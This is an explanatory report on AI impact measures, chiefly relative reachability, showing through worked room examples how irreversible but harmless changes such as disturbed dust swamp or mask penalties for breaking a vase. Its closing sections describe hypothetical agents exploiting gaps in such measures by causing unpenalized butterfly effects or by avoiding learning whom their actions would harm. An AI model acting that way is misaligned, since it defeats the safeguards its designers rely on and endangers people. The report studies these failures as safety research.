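# Why impact measures penalize irreversible but harmless changes

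## What is an impact measure, and which changes are irreversible but harmless?

An impact measure is a penalty subtracted from an AI agent's reward, based on how much the agent's action changed the world or the agent's own options. AI safety researchers began proposing such penalties in the mid-2010s to prevent damage that an agent's designers had not thought to forbid. Some of the best-known proposals penalize irreversible changes most, because people usually think of damage as something breaking and staying broken. But many irreversible changes are harmless. For example, a robot that crosses a dusty floor rearranges the dust in a way that nobody can reverse, and a measure that tracks the dust can penalize this much as it would penalize smashing a vase.

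### A general penalty instead of a list

The standard example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which imagines a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain on its task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small test environments for problems like this one, gives a similar reason for wanting a general heuristic, which is that explicit lists of safety constraints take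 a lot of work and are brittle.

The list also grows with the power of the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that if a goal comes with the clause "don't kill anyone", a stronger system needs further clauses about imprisonment, then about happiness and perceived liberty, and so on. They propose instead to keep the system's total effect on the world small. A system told to make paperclips would then make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone, even though the goal would be dangerous for a powerful system to pursue without limit.

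Amodei and colleagues called such a penalty an "impact regularizer". They wanted one partly because side effects may resemble each other across tasks more than the tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but neither should knock over the furniture. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described the work on the podcast AXRP as a minimalistic form of value alignment. Human values are complicated, and a rough heuristic such as low impact might be easier to capture and still rule out the worst outcomes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) extends the concern from imaginary robots to software. It proposes reversibility classes for the tool calls of AI agents and cites a reachability penalty among its precedents.

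### The penalty and its baseline

The formal version uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial which behavior earns the most reward. A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment, such as "robot at the door, vase intact". An *action* is what the agent does in one time step. The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

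With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, given the current state sₜ and the action aₜ. The action leads to a new state, sₜ₊₁. The formula compares this with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁, and the deviation measure d turns the difference into a number. The factor β sets the price of a unit of deviation. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the same form and find that it covers most proposals in the literature.

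If β, the weight on the penalty, is too low, the agent breaks the vase despite the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein, whose earlier formula has the same form, put an upper bound on the task reward but not on the penalty, so that success at the task can never outweigh unlimited impact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs.

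The baseline is a separate choice, and three versions are common. The *starting-state baseline* is the environment as it was when the agent began. It works where only the agent changes things, but elsewhere the agent is also penalized for what other people do. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant, where the agent has a reason to take a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer can eat it, because nobody can bring the sushi back once it is eaten.

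The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the start. Armstrong and Levinstein use a similar baseline, the world in which nobody managed to switch the system on. The customer eats the sushi in the inaction baseline too, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. But this baseline may lead an agent to undo its own good work. If its task is to lift a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks, it can collect the reward and then put the vase back to match the baseline, in which the vase broke.

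The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. With this baseline, the impact measure penalizes each change once, at the step where the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. The comparison can miss delayed effects, since a vase that the agent has just set on the belt is still intact when the states are compared. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare how the two states would develop if the agent did nothing from then on.

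*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses such baselines as reference points for measuring impact, not as standards for judging performance. Doing nothing, for example, can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that a system driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting.

Relative reachability measures deviation by how much the agent's ability to reach each state has fallen, averaged over all states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve a set of goals other than its task. Both measure what the agent could still do, rather than how far objects have moved.

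### Why leave human values out?

An impact measure is *value-agnostic* if it is computed without information about what people want. The term comes from a list of desirable properties that Alex Turner, who introduced AUP, wrote in 2018 and has since rejected as a way to grade measures. In Turner's example, the share of initially accessible states that remain accessible is value-agnostic, while the output of a neural network trained to score how much "bad change" lies between two states is not.

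Turner quoted *value laden*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, for the opposite notion. A category is value-laden if an agent could not reliably determine it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Suppose a cancer cure raises a patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 percent. Probably nobody would mind. If it raises serotonin by 5 percent and the patient's emotional state changes significantly, most people would call that important. An AI with an excellent model of human biology could forecast both changes but would be unable to tell which one matters.

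Leaving human values out of an impact penalty can help it work when the agent's objective is mistaken, which is when designers need it. If the penalty relied on a learned model of those values, the error that spoiled the objective could spoil the penalty too. Turner added that a penalty that could robustly tell good changes from bad ones would fully solve the alignment problem, since an agent that simply minimized it would already be doing what people want.

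Another hope was that impact in general is a simpler idea than bad impact. Arbital's *Low impact* suggests that an agent might learn "have fewer side effects" from a manageable number of examples, whereas a list of bad effects has no simple core and is of little use once the agent can affect something the list omits. *value laden* compares the broader category to a library of every possible book, which holds less information than a library with one book in it. The comparison also shows why a category broad enough to include everything people care about, without a description of what they care about, will include other things as well. Penalties for harmless changes are thus a foreseeable result of the approach, and how serious a drawback they are remains an open question.

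Turner later hoped that an impact measure might keep even a very capable agent with a slightly wrong goal from doing great damage, whatever that goal was. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes this hope and is quite skeptical of it.

### Harmful, necessary and harmless changes

A change is *irreversible* if no sequence of actions available to the agent can restore the earlier condition. A change is *harmless* if it doesn't make it harder for anyone to get what they want. Irreversibility depends on what the agent can do and harmlessness depends on what people want, so knowing whether a change has one property doesn't tell us whether it has the other.

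A robot that breaks a precious vase it could have walked around causes an irreversible and harmful change. Impact penalties exist to prevent this kind of change, so a measure that penalizes it is working as intended.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it, which is one reason they prefer a penalty to a rule. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward by walking around a vase, gains 50 by making an omelette, and loses 5 by breaking either the vase or the eggs. It walks around the vase because the detour loses less reward than the penalty, and it breaks the eggs because the omelette gains more than the penalty takes away. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a breakage is bad, so the robot makes the right choice in both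 cases because of the other rewards.

Suppose the robot disturbs some dust, or cracks a cup that nobody will ever want again. These changes are as irreversible as breaking the vase, but they leave nobody worse off. If the penalty for disturbing the dust is also 5, the robot will take any detour that avoids the dust and reduces its task reward by less than 5. The task reward cannot correct this as it did for the eggs, because the task does not require disturbing the dust. This report covers only changes of this kind, which are both irreversible and harmless.

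The usual definition of a side effect includes irreversible but harmless changes. On AXRP, Krakovna defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective, a definition that covers needlessly disturbed dust as well as a needlessly broken vase. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects as a proxy for harm to the interests of others, but noted that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Lindner and colleagues divide impact into negative, neutral and positive, and argue that measuring only its size can lead to poor behavior.

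Harmless changes are also far more common than the vase example suggests. Every action has consequences that spread and alter things "subtly but irreversibly", as Armstrong and Levinstein put it, and it matters little if the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. A measure that counted every such change would be useless. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, asks for a measure that captures every change to anything a human might care about, without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low impact. Penalizing a plan because it rearranges dust would be one of these false alarms.

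### A room with a vase and some dust

The problem is easier to compute in a small imaginary room, where a robot can move freely between ten positions. The room holds a vase, which is intact or broken, and some dust, which is undisturbed or disturbed. From any position, the robot can break the vase or disturb the dust, either one without the other, but it can repair neither. The vase and the dust are *one-way features*, which are details in the description of the room that can change but never change back. With ten positions, two conditions of the vase and two of the dust, there are 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states.

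Only the robot changes anything in the room, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same state, with the robot where it began, the vase intact and the dust undisturbed. The stepwise baseline differs once the robot has acted, but when the robot first disturbs the dust, the dust is undisturbed in that baseline too. Whether the dust counts therefore does not depend on which of the three baselines is used.

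Suppose the room's owner treasures the vase and nobody has any use for the old arrangement of the dust. Neither fact is part of the forty states or the moves between them. If we swapped the words "vase" and "dust" in the description, and likewise "broken" and "disturbed", the same moves would be possible.

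## Why does relative reachability penalize rearranged dust?

Relative reachability penalizes an agent according to how many states it can no longer reach. A robot that disturbs some dust can never again reach a state with the dust in its old arrangement, so every such state adds to the penalty, whether or not anyone wants it back. In the room with the vase and the dust, disturbing the dust incurs the same penalty as breaking the vase. With many specks of dust the result is worse, because once the robot has disturbed them, breaking the vase adds almost nothing to the penalty.

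### Reachability, unreachability and relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, an earlier version of their paper on the stepwise baseline, build the measure from the reachability of one state from another. Imagine that an agent in state x receives a reward of 1 for arriving at state y and nothing for anything else. The reachability of y from x, written R(x; y), is the value of the best policy for this imaginary task:

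R(x; y) = maximum over all policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Because of the discount, even damage the agent can repair adds to the penalty. Krakovna explained on AXRP that if a robot needs time to mend a broken vase, states with an intact vase are less reachable than if it had walked around the vase.

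The undiscounted form ignores time. It is the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent ever arrives:

R₁(x; y) = maximum over all policies of P(N < ∞)

If every action has only one possible outcome, undiscounted reachability is 1 when some sequence of actions leads from x to y and 0 otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted form approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. A penalty based on the undiscounted form applies only to irreversible changes, so it is simpler to use for the dust.

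The most direct penalty of this kind is *unreachability*, 1 − R(current; baseline), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline from the current state. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it because breaking one vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred.

*Relative reachability* takes into account the agent's access to every state, and not only to the baseline:

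d(current; baseline) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is its size. For each state s, we subtract its reachability from the current state from its reachability from the baseline. A positive result means the agent has lost some access to s. We replace negative results, which mean the agent has gained access, with 0. The penalty is the average of these numbers over all states. The 2018 version adds them up without dividing by |S|, which changes only the penalty's scale, and adjusting β offsets this.

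Relative reachability counts gains as 0 so that they can't cancel losses. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent may have as many options as before, so a penalty on the net loss of options could be zero even though the sushi is gone. Counting gains as 0 also means that an agent that saves a vase from falling off the belt receives no penalty in the undiscounted version, because it could still break the vase later.

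### Twenty states lost either way

From the baseline, the robot can reach all forty states of the room, so each has an undiscounted reachability of 1.

Suppose the robot disturbs the dust. It can still go to any of the ten positions, with the vase intact or broken, but the dust will stay disturbed. That leaves 10 × 2 × 1 = 20 reachable states. The reachability of each of the other 20 has dropped from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 20/40 = 1/2.

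Suppose it breaks the vase instead. It can still go to any of the ten positions, with the dust undisturbed or disturbed, but the vase stays broken. That leaves 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 reachable states, and the penalty is again 1/2.

The figures for this room, here and below, are this report's own calculations from the published formula, not Krakovna and colleagues'. Their paper contains a very similar example, with two vases and four states, in which breaking one vase incurs a penalty of 1/2. The arithmetic is the same if we call the other vase a patch of dust.

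With a discount, the penalties for breaking the vase and disturbing the dust are still equal for every value of γ, because the two are interchangeable in the description of the room. The penalties could differ if the two features had different structures. An intact vase that the robot could carry around would account for more states than a vase fixed in place, so breaking it would incur a larger penalty, even if the vase were worthless.

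The formula gives every lost state the same weight, whether or not anyone wants it. It therefore penalizes losing access to undesirable states too, although *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes relative reachability as a penalty on losing access to "desirable states". A robot that permanently removed the only fire hazard in a house would be penalized for losing access to every state in which the house has burned down.

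A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives a reason for the equal weights. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. A robot that has broken a vase, for example, can't put flowers in it afterwards. The agent therefore gets a reward for being able to complete an unknown future task. The task is always to reach some particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal, with probability 1/|S|. To avoid rewarding the agent for interfering with other people, the method gives no extra credit for doing better on a future task than the agent would have done from the baseline. If each action has only one possible outcome, this reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

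In this version, 1/|S| is the chance that s will be the goal of the next task. Twenty of the forty possible goals have undisturbed dust, so the robot protects the dust as if there were an even chance that its owner would next ask for a state with the old arrangement, even though the owner is very unlikely to do so.

Krakovna and colleagues call the equal chances a simple choice. They expect tasks of this kind to cover a wide variety of goals, since a robot that has kept two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. This is a reason to include every state among the possible goals, but not to treat them all as equally likely. In their 2018 paper, they had already noted that people often value access to some states much more than others, and they left weighting the states to future work. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines a goal as a set of states, so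 "vase intact" could be one goal instead of twenty.

### How disturbed dust hides a broken vase

So far the dust has been a single feature. Suppose instead that the room has k specks, each of which the robot can disturb but never put back. This gives 10 × 2 × 2ᵏ states, or 20,480 if k is 10.

If the robot disturbs all ten specks, it can still reach 20 states, since it can be in any of ten positions with the vase intact or broken. The penalty is 1 − 20/20,480, or about 0.999. If it then breaks the vase, it can reach only 10 states, and the penalty rises to 1 − 10/20,480, or about 0.9995. Breaking the vase adds about 0.0005. Breaking it before touching any dust would have added 0.5, about a thousand times as much.

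In general, disturbing all k specks costs 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, and breaking the vase afterwards adds 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾:

| Specks of dust | States in the room | Penalty for disturbing all the dust | Added by then breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 160 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 640 | 0.969 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 0.999 | 0.0005 |

The order matters because each one-way change halves the number of states the robot can still reach. The first change adds 1/2 to the penalty, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, whatever the objects are. The penalty for breaking the vase therefore depends on how many one-way changes the robot has already made.

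This is enough to change what the robot does. In the earlier example, the robot lost 5 units of reward for breaking the vase and 1 for walking around it. A penalty of 5 corresponds to β = 10, since β is multiplied by 1/2 for the first change. Once the robot has disturbed three specks, the penalty for breaking the vase is only 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625. This is less than the 1 unit it loses by walking around, so it breaks the vase, although its owner values the vase as much as before.

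The same halving applies to valuable objects. In the two-vase example, breaking the first vase adds 1/2 to the penalty and breaking the second adds only 1/4. The total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is just under 1, less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues required each further irreversible change to increase the penalty, and it does, but they did not specify by how much.

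Relative reachability was meant to fix a very similar fault. In an *AI Safety* blog post about the measure, Krakovna (2018) wrote that plain unreachability creates a "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has already made the baseline unreachable has nothing more to lose. Krakovna and colleagues later gave the example of a reward for reversibility that is the same whether the agent breaks an egg or sets the kitchen on fire. With relative reachability, an agent that has broken an egg still has a reason not to start a fire. But the penalty can never exceed 1, and ten disturbed specks already bring it to 0.999, so destroying everything else in the room could add no more than 0.001.

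The robot has no reason to disturb dust just to reduce the penalty for the vase, because disturbing the dust adds a penalty of at least 1/2 and the reduction is always less than 1/2. The problem arises when the robot disturbs the dust anyway, for instance because its task takes it across a dusty floor.

### Why the stepwise baseline does not help

The stepwise baseline may look like a solution because the dust no longer counts as a difference when the robot breaks the vase. The ten specks are disturbed in both the current state and the baseline. Breaking the vase halves the number of states the robot can reach, from 20 in the baseline to 10.

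But the formula divides the 10 lost states by all 20,480 states in the room, including 20,460 that were already out of reach, so the penalty for the vase is again about 0.0005. Dividing by the 20 states that were still reachable would bring it back to 1/2. However, the penalty for each speck would then also be 1/2, so the penalties for disturbing ten of them one at a time would add up to 5 instead of 0.999.

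A robot that plans ahead has almost no reason to spare the vase even before it disturbs the dust. Suppose its task will take it across the dust in any case, and it adds up the penalties for the whole trip without discounting the later ones. With the stepwise baseline, the total penalty for disturbing the ten specks is about 0.999. Breaking the vase first raises the total only to about 0.9995, because the broken vase halves the penalty for each speck that follows. The difference is 0.0005, the same as before.

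With a starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot is penalized for the total deviation at every step. If it breaks a vase after disturbing the ten specks, the penalty at each later step rises by 0.0005. This increase recurs instead of applying only once, but the penalties for the dust recur for just as long.

On AXRP, Krakovna gave a different reason for now preferring the inaction baseline. Suppose an agent leaves a house to go shopping, and the wind will knock something over if the door stays open. Once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline includes an open door, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close it. In the inaction baseline, the door was never opened, so the penalty does give the agent a reason to close it. But switching baselines for this reason would not change the dust problem.

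### Why changing β does not help

If the robot is too careful about dust, lowering β, the weight on the whole penalty, reduces the penalties for rearranging dust and breaking the vase by the same proportion.

Suppose there is a single speck, and a detour around either the speck or the vase reduces the robot's reward by 1. The robot will disturb the speck only if the penalty for doing so, β/2, is less than 1, so β must be below 2. But then the penalty for breaking the vase is also less than 1, so the robot breaks it. No value of β makes the robot ignore the dust and still protect the vase.

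A suitable β can exist if the detours differ in length. Suppose that avoiding the dust lowers the robot's reward by 3 units and avoiding the vase still lowers it by 1. With one speck and the stepwise baseline, any β between 4 and 6 works. The penalty for disturbing the dust is then less than the 3 units lost by avoiding it, and the penalty for breaking the vase, which is β/4 once the speck is disturbed, is more than the 1 unit lost by avoiding it. This works only because the dust happens to be harder to avoid. If the dust were easier to avoid than the vase, the robot would avoid the dust and break the vase over some range of β.

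If the robot must either disturb two specks together or avoid both, no value of β makes it walk through the dust and spare the vase, even with the helpful difference in detours. Disturbing both specks adds a penalty of 3β/4, so β must be below 4 for the robot to walk through them. Breaking the vase then adds β/8, so β must be above 8 for the robot to spare it.

Raising β also fails when the task requires disturbing the dust. Krakovna and colleagues, in their work on future tasks, choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. Suppose the task is worth 50 units and the robot must disturb ten specks to complete it. Then β can be at most about 50, and breaking the vase adds only about 0.02 to the penalty, far less than the 1 unit lost by taking the detour. Protecting the vase would require a β above 2,048, but then the penalty for the dust alone would exceed 2,000 units and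 the robot would not attempt the task. Without the dust, β could be as high as the designer liked, since the task would require no irreversible change. The 2018 paper suggests finding a suitable β automatically, but no suitable value exists in this case.

Lindner and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a chemical plant. An AI system runs the plant and earns reward for the rate of production, minus an impact penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty does not distinguish harmless waste, such as oxygen, from toxic waste, so the system may choose a reaction whose waste is mostly toxic over one that releases a larger mass of harmless waste. A high weight on the penalty shuts the plant down, and a lower one allows it to run and perhaps release the toxic waste. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues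 warn that a single reduction may take the system straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

Krakovna has raised the same concern about impact measures in general. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 LessWrong discussion, she put irrelevant factors at the top of her list of concerns. She expected that, in the real world, things nobody cares about, such as heat dissipation and the positions of air molecules, would dominate an impact measure. A penalty large enough to deter actions that people consider high-impact would then also deter ones they consider low-impact, so making an agent safer would also make it much less useful.

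## How does the penalty depend on how finely the world is described?

Air molecules can dominate a reachability penalty only if the listed states distinguish between different arrangements of them. The forty states of the room with the vase don't, because they describe only the robot's position, the vase and the dust. Whoever draws up the list decides what to leave out, and that decision can change the penalty that relative reachability gives the same sweep of a broom from 0 to almost 1.

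### From microstates to features

Krakovna sets out four levels of description, each of which depends only on the one before. The most detailed level consists of *microstates*, which are complete physical configurations, down to the quarks. An agent receives only *observations*, such as the pixels of a camera image, and a vast number of microstates produce the same image. The designer, or the agent's own learning algorithm, then groups the observations into *macrostates*, a step called *coarse-graining*, and treats all the observations in a macrostate as the same state. Finally, the macrostates may break down into *features*, such as the robot's position and the vase's condition.

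Krakovna defines the impact measure over the macrostates. The set S in the relative reachability formula is therefore a set of groups, and regrouping can change the penalty even though nothing in the room is different.

The terms "microstate" and "macrostate" come from statistical mechanics, which explains the behavior of gases and other large systems in terms of their molecules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) defines the microstate of a gas as the position and momentum of every molecule, and its macrostate by properties that people can measure, such as volume and temperature. Swapping two molecules changes the microstate but not the macrostate. Each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate. Krakovna's macrostates instead group observations, so they cannot reflect differences that the agent's sensors don't detect.

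### Irreversible under which description?

Suppose someone lifts a cup of tea and puts it back. The earlier state has returned if it is described only as "cup on the table", but not if the description includes the position of every molecule in the tea, which nobody could restore. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, similarly pointed out that reaching a state clearly wouldn't be feasible if it meant returning every air molecule to its exact position.

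Irreversibility in physics also depends on a choice of description. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a wall confines a gas to the left half of a box. When someone removes the wall, the gas spreads through the whole box, and nobody ever sees it gather on the left again. Yet the laws governing the molecules allow every process to run backwards. The one-way behavior appears only in the macrostates. *Where was past low-entropy?* (Rovelli, 2018) gives the usual explanation in terms of entropy, which measures how many microstates a macrostate contains. The vast majority of microstates in a low-entropy macrostate develop into microstates of a higher-entropy one.

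Balian, in *Information in statistical physics*, describes an experiment in which a seemingly irreversible change turns out to be reversible. Many atomic nuclei in a liquid behave like small magnets, and a magnetic pulse points them all the same way. They then drift out of step, because the magnetic field around them is not quite uniform and they rotate at slightly different speeds. The total magnetization, the only thing the experimenter can measure, falls to zero, and the change looks permanent. But a second pulse puts the fast nuclei behind the slow ones by the angle they had gained. After the same amount of time has passed again, the nuclei line up and the magnetization returns. Balian concludes that "irreversibility itself is relative", and compares the experimenter to a conjurer who knows the hidden order in a shuffled pack of cards.

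The comparison with physics is limited because extra detail has opposite effects in the two cases. Balian lists increasingly detailed descriptions of a gas, each with its own entropy. In the complete description, the entropy of an isolated gas never changes, so the irreversibility disappears. A household robot, however, cannot reverse the motion of molecules, so the more detail its designer adds to the description, the more things the robot can disturb and never restore.

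### One sweep of the broom

Suppose the robot has a broom, and one sweep permanently pushes the dust into the cracks between the floorboards. The description distinguishes M ways the dust can end up, and the robot can choose among them. The dust then has M + 1 possible conditions, counting the undisturbed one, so the room has 10 × 2 × (M + 1) = 20(M + 1) states.

Before the sweep, the robot can reach all of them. Afterwards the dust cannot change again, so the robot can reach only the 20 states that have the dust in its new arrangement. The undiscounted penalty is

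1 − 20 / (20(M + 1)) = M/(M + 1)

Breaking the vase still rules out exactly half of the states, however many there are. These figures and the earlier ones for the room are original to this report.

| How the description treats the dust | States in the room | Penalty for the sweep | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Undisturbed, or swept (M = 1) | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
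| Undisturbed, or one of 9 arrangements | 200 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Undisturbed, or one of 99 arrangements | 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Whenever M is above 1, the measure penalizes sweeping the dust more than breaking the vase. If β is 10, as in the earlier examples, and M is 99, the robot will give up as much as 9.9 units of reward to avoid sweeping the dust but only 5 to avoid breaking the vase. Once it has swept, breaking the vase adds only 0.005 to the deviation, so the sweep also almost removes the penalty for breaking the vase, as many separate specks did.

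The dust ranks higher only because the description divides it more finely. If the description also distinguished 999 patterns of shards, breaking the vase would incur a penalty of 0.999, and the vase would again rank higher. The order could therefore depend on the resolution of a camera, which its manufacturer chose without knowing about the vase.

The result also depends on the robot being able to choose where the dust goes, which with a real broom is partly a matter of chance. If each of the M arrangements is equally likely, each has an undiscounted reachability of only 1/M from the baseline. The penalty for the sweep is then (2 − 1/M)/(M + 1), and the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/(M + 1). With 99 arrangements, these are about 0.02 and 0.01.

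The penalty for the dust is still almost twice the penalty for the vase, but both are now close to zero. Breaking the vase mostly rules out states that the robot had little chance of reaching anyway. With β at 10, breaking the vase now reduces the robot's reward by only 0.1, so the robot will break it to avoid a detour that loses 1 unit. Describing the things the robot controls in more detail makes it too careful about them, whereas extra detail about things it disturbs at random weakens the protection of everything else. As before, raising β would raise both penalties in proportion.

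### Descriptions that lose the vase

Leaving the dust out of the description solves the problem in this room, but a designer who merges states to leave out the dust may leave out the vase too. If the description records only where the robot is, the room has ten states, and the robot can reach all ten whether or not the vase is broken, so breaking it incurs no penalty.

The coarsest description groups every state of the world into a single macrostate. Krakovna and colleagues set the reachability of a state from itself at 1, so this macrostate stays fully reachable whatever the agent does. The penalty is therefore zero whether the agent sweeps the floor, breaks the vase or burns down the house.

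A description can also be slightly too coarse, which is harder to notice. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of someone who prefers green vases to red ones. If the description treats all intact vases alike, a robot that permanently paints the green vase red receives no penalty.

Merging states at random won't help either. The description with M = 1 merges all 99 arrangements of swept dust into one, but still gives the sweep a penalty of 0.5. To bring the penalty to zero, the designer has to merge the swept dust with the undisturbed dust while keeping the intact vase separate from the broken one. Krakovna concluded on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to the human reward function, which scores outcomes by how much people want them. For this room, that rule gives the right penalties, 0 for the dust and 0.5 for the vase.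 But to apply it, the designer has to know that nobody cares about the dust, and a value-agnostic measure may not use that information.

### Details that last but do not matter

It would help to have a rule that picks out the important variables without reference to what people want. Physicists need a similar rule for choosing which details to ignore, and they don't fully agree on one. A classic argument by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann divides the possible states of a molecule into the cells of a grid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several attempts to justify the grid and finds none entirely satisfactory.

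By Balian's practical criterion, slow variables are a natural choice of description when they change much more slowly than the rest. Slow variables, such as the density and temperature of a gas, follow equations of their own, so a physicist can predict them without tracking the molecules. The remaining variables change so fast that their details soon stop mattering to the prediction.

A rule that keeps only lasting details would remove air molecules from a household robot's description of the world, but it would probably keep dust. Dust that has settled in a crack stays there for months, and its position next week depends on its position today, just as a vase's does. The same is true of scratches on a table leg, crumbs under the fridge and the order of magazines in a pile. The rule therefore doesn't separate harmless changes from harmful ones, since both can last.

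A detailed description of an ordinary house would contain far more of these lasting details than vases. The details that the agent changed during a task would hide a broken vase, as the specks of dust did.

Such a description is also hard to compute with. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the reachability of every state from every other, which means 4 million pairs for the 2,000 states in the table. They say the exact measure is intractable beyond simple grid environments and suggest using a set of representative states. That would make the calculation manageable, but a person or an algorithm has to choose them. If most of the chosen states differ only in the dust, the dust will still dominate the penalty.

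### Details that never repeat

Air molecules cause a different problem from dust, because they move whether or not the robot does anything. In a chaotic system, tiny differences soon grow into large ones. In the 2019 discussion, Krakovna worried that in a "chaotic world" every action, including inaction, is irreversible and leads to a different set of future states. An impact measure over such states cannot distinguish a careful action from a destructive one.

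For example, suppose the robot has ten steps left and four possible actions at each step: do nothing, walk, sweep, or strike the vase. Suppose the description also includes the air, so every sequence of actions leads to a different state and no state ever recurs. There are then 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,101 states. After any first action, the robot can reach 349,525 of them.

With the starting-state baseline, the penalty after the first step is 0.75 for all four actions, so doing nothing is no better than striking the vase. With either inaction baseline, doing nothing has no penalty, and the other three actions each have a penalty of 0.25. The robot then has a reason to stand still, but if it moves, the penalty doesn't encourage it to spare the vase.

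Arbital describes this as an impact metric that every action already maximizes, so it no longer affects which action the agent chooses. The page gives an extreme version, in which impact is the number of variables an action affects. Even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational influence on atoms across the galaxy, so every action affects every variable within its reach.

Arbital also warns that this failure might not show up in testing. Early in training, an AI may have a simple model of its surroundings in which most actions leave most things untouched, so the penalty works as its designers hoped. A more capable version may learn that all its actions disturb every particle, and the penalty then no longer affects its choices. A penalty defined over atoms might instead drop to zero when the AI concludes that there are only quarks. The description of the world can therefore change after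 the designers have approved it, because the AI has learned more physics.

Krakovna responds to the chaotic-world concern by arguing that an agent can preserve options even where it cannot preserve exact states. Suppose one of the goals in the measure is to have a vase in the room. The air differs in every branch of the future, but the agent can achieve this goal only in the branches where the vase is intact. In the example with ten steps, the agent would lose the goal only by breaking the vase, so walking and sweeping would no longer receive the same penalty as breaking it.

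Relative reachability can be repaired in the same way. On AXRP, Krakovna noted that a measure can use the reachability of sets of states instead of single states, and gave "all states with an intact vase" as an example. (Whether attainable utility preservation avoids the dependence on description altogether is disputed.) But someone has to choose the sets, and including "all states with the dust in its old arrangement" brings back the penalty for the dust. Krakovna expected chaotic effects to stop being an issue only if designers first found a set of goals that irrelevant factors did not dominate. The reply therefore solves the problem of the air molecules but not that of the dust.

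### Butterfly effects

Chaos also affects things that people do care about. A *butterfly effect* is a large and hard-to-predict consequence of a small action. In Krakovna's example, taking a different route to work may result in different people being born. A coarser description can't remove this effect, since any sensible description distinguishes between worlds in which different people exist. If the measure counts such effects, no action has a low impact.

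According to Krakovna, people avoid this problem by holding each other responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. For example, someone who walks into a busy street is responsible for being hit by a car, but someone hit by a falling brick isn't responsible for that. An impact measure could follow the same rule and ignore butterfly effects, but an AI might be able to produce them on purpose. If the measure doesn't hold anyone responsible for hurricanes, an agent could start one that served its goals without penalty. Arbital describes such an agent reasoning that its actions will move all the air in the atmosphere anyway, so the air might as well end up somewhere useful.

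Penalizing only foreseeable effects would cover a hurricane that the agent planned. But the penalty would then depend on what the agent knows, which would give the agent a reason to avoid learning who its actions would hurt. Arbital raises the question of whether such an agent could release poisons into the environment as long as it did not know who would be hurt.

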